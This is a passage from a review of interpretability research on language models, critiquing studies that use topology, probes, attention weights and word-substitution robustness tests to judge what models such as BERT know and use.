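### Topology of hidden states and word vectors

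Hidden states take less space to store than attention maps because each layer has one vector per token instead of one weight per pair of tokens. In *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Sayeedi (2026) argues that hidden states also reflect meaning better, since attention sinks distort any graph built from attention weights.

Sayeedi linked two tokens if the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeded a threshold, then looked for a path between two words with unrelated meanings. A path exists exactly when the two words are in the same connected component, so this measures H0 at a fixed threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a path existed in 2% of texts at a threshold of 0.83, 15.5% at 0.79 and 48.5% at 0.75. These figures rise steadily as the threshold falls, though Sayeedi calls the transition sudden.

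There were almost no paths in the second layer, and Sayeedi concludes that the deeper layers build the connections between concepts. Another explanation is that hidden states in deep layers generally point in similar directions, as Sayeedi notes in reviewing earlier work. At the same threshold, a deep layer would have more links between tokens, related or not. The comparison would be fairer if the thresholds were chosen to give each layer the same number of links.

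*Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2026) reviews several studies that do use persistent homology. According to this review, Fitz and colleagues compared the hidden states of Transformers and LSTMs layer by layer and found that LSTMs had a richer topology that was specific to natural language. LSTMs are generally weaker language models, so a richer topology evidently doesn't mean a better grasp of language. Fayyazi and colleagues object that the study's main measure leaves out connected components.

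Gardinazzi and colleagues applied zigzag persistence to hidden states to see which topological features survive from one layer to the next. They used the results to decide which layers to remove, since layers that change little should be redundant. It is unclear how well this worked, because Fayyazi and colleagues describe the loss in performance as minimal in one place and substantial in another.

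Draganov and Skiena worked with word vectors, where the points are the words of a language instead of the tokens of a text. Uchendu and Le list the study as an investigation of the family tree of the Indo-European languages, and Fayyazi and colleagues cite it as evidence that the barcodes of word vectors contain linguistic information. But that information concerns whole languages, so a barcode could help to place Italian near Spanish without containing anything about the structure of an Italian sentence.

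Fayyazi and colleagues use hidden states to find the entry in a set of security logs that a model's answer depends on. They remove one log at a time, measure how much the barcode of the answer's hidden states changes in each layer, and take the log that causes the largest change as the source. The method identified the right log more than 97% of the time on average across four models, and its precision was over 39 points higher than the best baseline's.

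This works because the answer stays fixed while its context changes. That also allows a simpler measure, the average distance between each answer token's hidden states with and without the log. This measure would be a useful addition to the baselines that Fayyazi and colleagues describe, which include text similarity, judgements by language models and scores for individual tokens.

### Topology of written reasoning

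In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. They compared three ways of prompting GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini to reason: in a chain, where each step follows the last; in a tree, where the model explores several branches; and in a graph, where it can also merge them.

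A separate sentence encoder turned each step into a vector. Li and colleagues then adjusted each vector for its step's position in the chain, tree or graph, and computed barcodes of the resulting points. The table gives accuracy and the average number of loops per problem.

| Model and question set | Accuracy: chain, tree, graph | Loops: chain, tree, graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 0.670, 0.755, 0.790 | 0.08, 0.27, 0.70 |
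| GPT-4o-mini, MATH | 0.475, 0.617, 0.657 | 0.12, 0.25, 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MATH | 0.433, 0.516, 0.600 | 0.14, 0.26, 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU | 0.545, 0.517, 0.529 | 0.04, 0.27, 0.36 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a richer topology goes with higher accuracy. This holds for the two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, but on MMLU, which covers many subjects, GPT-3.5-turbo did best with the chain, which had the fewest loops. For GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, they give the tree's accuracy as 0.541 in one table and 0.521 in another. The chain scored 0.529, so it isn't clear whether the tree or the chain did better.

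The link between loops and accuracy could also arise because trees and graphs let the model try more approaches. Trying more approaches can raise accuracy by itself, and it produces more steps, each of which adds an H0 bar. Some of the loops may come from the adjustment for position, which moves the points to reflect the shape of the tree or graph that the researchers imposed.

When Li and colleagues looked only at the final path to the answer, the relationship reversed, and higher accuracy went with fewer steps and loops. That is closer to Kapulkin and Kershaw's finding that more capable models tend to write reasoning with simpler topology. Like Kapulkin and Kershaw's barcodes, Li and colleagues' describe only the written text, and the vectors come from a different model than the one that did the reasoning.

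## Do the features show what a model knows and uses?

The conclusion that a model knows grammar and uses that knowledge combines three claims, which need different evidence. A classifier's success at judging sentences from the model's barcodes is not enough to establish all three.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the acceptability studies provide |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier can read acceptability from the features | Scores above chance on new sentences | Yes, even with frozen models |
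| The model learned the information from plain text | A frozen model that beats the same model with random weights | Frozen models, but no comparison with random weights |
| The model uses the information | A change in its judgements when researchers alter its attention | Nothing so far |

### What fine-tuning adds to the attention maps

Suppose that by layer 8, the hidden states of a fine-tuned BERT already encode that "Maryann should leaving" is unacceptable. Later layers compute their queries and keys from those hidden states, so their attention weights can depend on that classification. For example, every token might attend slightly less to [SEP] when the sentence is unacceptable. A classifier that detects this difference is recovering the model's own classification, possibly without using the links between words.

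Perez and Reinauer's results on film reviews fit this explanation. BERT's MCC fell from 0.843 after 4 epochs of fine-tuning to 0.831 after 20, while the topological classifier's rose from 0.776 to 0.818. The attention maps became more useful to the classifier even though BERT got no better at the task. The need for fine-tuning, which Cherniavskii and colleagues list as a practical limitation of their classifiers, also makes the results harder to interpret.

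A classifier that only recovers the fine-tuned model's output should repeat the model's errors, so one check is to look at the sentences the model misclassifies. Kostenok and colleagues were able to predict BERT's errors on CoLA, which suggests that the maps contain information beyond the model's output, though the features they used weren't purely topological.

### Control tasks

A problem remains even when the model is frozen, because the classifier still learns from thousands of labelled sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

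Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses a word's hidden state to predict which of 45 tags it has, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary. If "dog" gets the tag for adverbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising individual words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

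| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the neural network can memorise almost any set of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise from the first layer.

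*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are trivial exercises in memorisation, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe appeared the least selective on a control task, but the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probes.

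No study of attention topology and acceptability appears to have run a control task, which would measure what the classifier can memorise. The controls in AlMarri's study (sentence length, the majority label and plain attention statistics) only test whether something simpler than a barcode would work.

To adapt the method to whole sentences, you could draw a random label for each possible first word, so that, for example, all sentences starting with "John" count as acceptable and all those starting with "the" as unacceptable. Giving each sentence its own random label wouldn't work, because hardly any sentence appears twice, so no probe could predict the labels of new ones. Barcodes don't record words, but a classifier with 1,440 features might recognise the attention patterns that common words produce. If it did well on this task, some of its success on CoLA could also come from recognising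 words.

### Models with random weights

An untrained baseline keeps BERT's design but replaces its learned weights with random ones. Whatever a classifier reads from such a model comes from the words, their order and the classifier's own training. The acceptability studies don't appear to include this baseline either.

There is some reason to expect low scores from an untrained BERT. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), an image model with random weights spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. If an untrained BERT did the same, its barcodes would contain only sentence length, which wasn't enough for AlMarri's classifier.

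But the attention of a random BERT is unlikely to be perfectly even. AlMarri's procedure rescales every feature to the same spread before training the classifier, which would magnify tiny differences between sentences. Random models have also done surprisingly well on other tasks, including one of Huber and Carenini's tests of discourse trees.

The baseline would be especially useful for minimal pairs. Cherniavskii and colleagues could repeat their search for the best heads on a RoBERTa with random weights to see how much of their result comes from the search alone. The search probably doesn't explain the whole result, because even the best single head of the trained RoBERTa did well, and choosing one head out of 144 leaves little room to learn grammar from the labels. RoBERTa therefore probably learned something related to acceptability from plain text, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

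### Does attention explain predictions?

Whether a model uses the information is part of an older dispute about attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that combine the hidden states of a bidirectional LSTM using one attention weight per word. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, replacing them with very different weights should change it.

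In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. Jain and Wallace found attention weights that focused on "was" instead and gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found weights with almost no overlap with the originals. One exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably decide the answer and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

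Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also found that some of the tasks didn't need attention. On one set of news articles, weighting all words equally lowered the model's F-score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it isn't surprising that shuffled weights work there.

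Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained "adversary" models to copy the original model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They succeeded, although the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then tested whether the weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table gives that network's F-score.

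| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the original weights carry information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much less useful, except on the anaemia data. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can give a plausible explanation of a prediction, but they advise caution to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation.

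The dispute hasn't fully ended. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still describes it as a debate, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts the critics' point that very different attention weights can give nearly the same output. Whether they can may depend on the task and on how you measure attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) couldn't get the adversary method to produce different weights for question answering or inference. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) reduced each attention map to its "efficient" part and found that different efficient maps gave different predictions.

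*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers moved from looking at attention to changing it, for instance by switching off a head and measuring the effect. Redundancy makes these experiments hard to interpret. If two heads do the same job, switching off only one of them has little effect, so both look unimportant.

A feature can also predict a model's behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to recognise correct bracket sequences. The training data fitted two rules, one that counts opening and closing brackets and one that checks whether they nest properly. The sequence ")(" separates the rules because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but does not nest properly. Models with attention heads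 that followed the nesting usually applied the nesting rule to such sequences. But when the researchers switched off these heads, they found that some had made the models less likely to apply that rule.

In their second experiment, which is closer to grammar, they trained 79 models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a rule based on word order and one based on sentence structure. An attention pattern that reflected the structure again predicted which models would follow the structural rule, but switching it off didn't change their behaviour on new sentences. Barcodes could likewise help predict what a model will do even if the attention they describe doesn't cause it.

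### What a causal test would look like

No part of BERT computes a barcode, so the model can't use one directly. It could still depend on what the barcode measures, such as whether strong links connect the whole sentence. To test this, you would change the connections in an attention head while keeping simpler statistics the same.

The six-token ring from the comparison with plain statistics shows how. Number the tokens 1 to 6 around the ring, with each token giving half its attention to each neighbour. Then remove the links 3–4 and 6–1 and add two others:

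| Links added | Result | H0 bars |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 4–6 | Two separate triangles | Four of length 0.5, one of length 1 |
| 1–4 and 3–6 | A ring in a different order | Five of length 0.5, as before |

Both changes replace two links and leave all four of AlMarri's plain statistics unchanged, but only the one that makes triangles changes the barcode. You would make each change inside the model, run the later layers, and see whether the model's judgement of the sentence changes. The reordered ring is an essential control, because any rewiring makes tokens take information from different words, which could affect the judgement by itself. If the triangles changed the judgement more often than the reordered ring did, over many sentences and heads, that would be good evidence that connectivity matters.

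Real attention maps are messier, but similar changes are possible. Swapping two weights within a row, other than the token's weight on itself, keeps the row's entropy and largest weight the same. The swaps would also have to preserve the average difference between the two directions. Since many heads carry the same signal, you would probably need to change several at once.

Nobody appears to have run this test, and AlMarri states that the November 2026 study didn't evaluate causal interpretability. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the closest experiment on topology, but it studies networks of neurons instead of tokens. Disabling the 1% of neurons with the most connections in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models reduced accuracy by 45% to 70%, more than disabling the most active neurons did. So highly connected neurons matter, but counting connections doesn't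 require persistent homology. Disabling the neurons also removed what they computed, so the experiment can't separate that loss from the effect of the network's shape.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention directly, making decoders attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but GPT-2 and a small Llama model got no better at using earlier context. A larger Llama model seemed to get worse, based on only two runs. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only at short distances, so it may have been too weak at the long distances where the models failed to improve.

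By contrast, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that its small models needed attention from a closing bracket to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers copied internal values from a correct run into a corrupted one. Copying them before the attention step in the layer where this link occurs restored almost none of the performance, while copying them after that step restored all of it. Attention can therefore cause a model's answers, but this link mattered because it connected two particular tokens, and a barcode doesn't record which tokens are connected.

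### Attacks that change BERT's verdict

Perez and Reinauer's robustness test might seem to show that BERT's attention maps retain knowledge that its output loses. They used software that replaces words in short film reviews until BERT's sentiment classification changes. In one case, replacing "bleak" with "eerie" in "Unflinchingly bleak and desperate" changed the classification from negative to positive. They chose sentiment because attacks on CoLA sentences mostly made acceptable sentences unacceptable, and in those cases a changed classification would be correct.

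They kept the 89 attacks that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, then gave the topological classifier BERT's attention maps for both versions of each review. Its verdict stayed the same for 46 of the 89 reviews. It had classified 83 of the original reviews correctly, and it still classified 40 of those correctly after the attack. The other six unchanged verdicts were wrong both times.

Perez and Reinauer conclude that the topological classifier is much more stable than BERT. But they kept only the 89 attacks that worked on BERT, so BERT was bound to fail on all of them, and almost any other classifier would look more stable. A fair comparison would also include attacks designed against the topological classifier and tested on BERT.

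Keeping the original label after an attack isn't always a sign of knowledge, either. A classifier that labeled every review positive would have been unaffected by all 89 attacks. Perez and Reinauer acknowledge that the altered reviews often make little sense. For example, "a charming and often affecting journey" became "a cutie and often afflicts journey". They suggest that the topological classifier may rely less on a sentence's overall meaning. That would make it more stable but would hardly show better understanding.

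The result shows that the classifier doesn't simply copy BERT's predictions, even though its input comes from a fine-tuned BERT. The attention maps may still reflect the right sentiment when BERT's output is wrong, or the classifier may follow BERT's predictions only roughly and miss small changes. Attack software of this kind usually stops as soon as the prediction changes, so many of the altered reviews were probably borderline cases for BERT, where even a slightly different classifier could disagree. Testing the same 89 attacks on a second BERT, fine-tuned with a different random seed, would help to separate these explanations. If the second BERT also kept about half of its predictions, the topological features would not be needed to explain the result.
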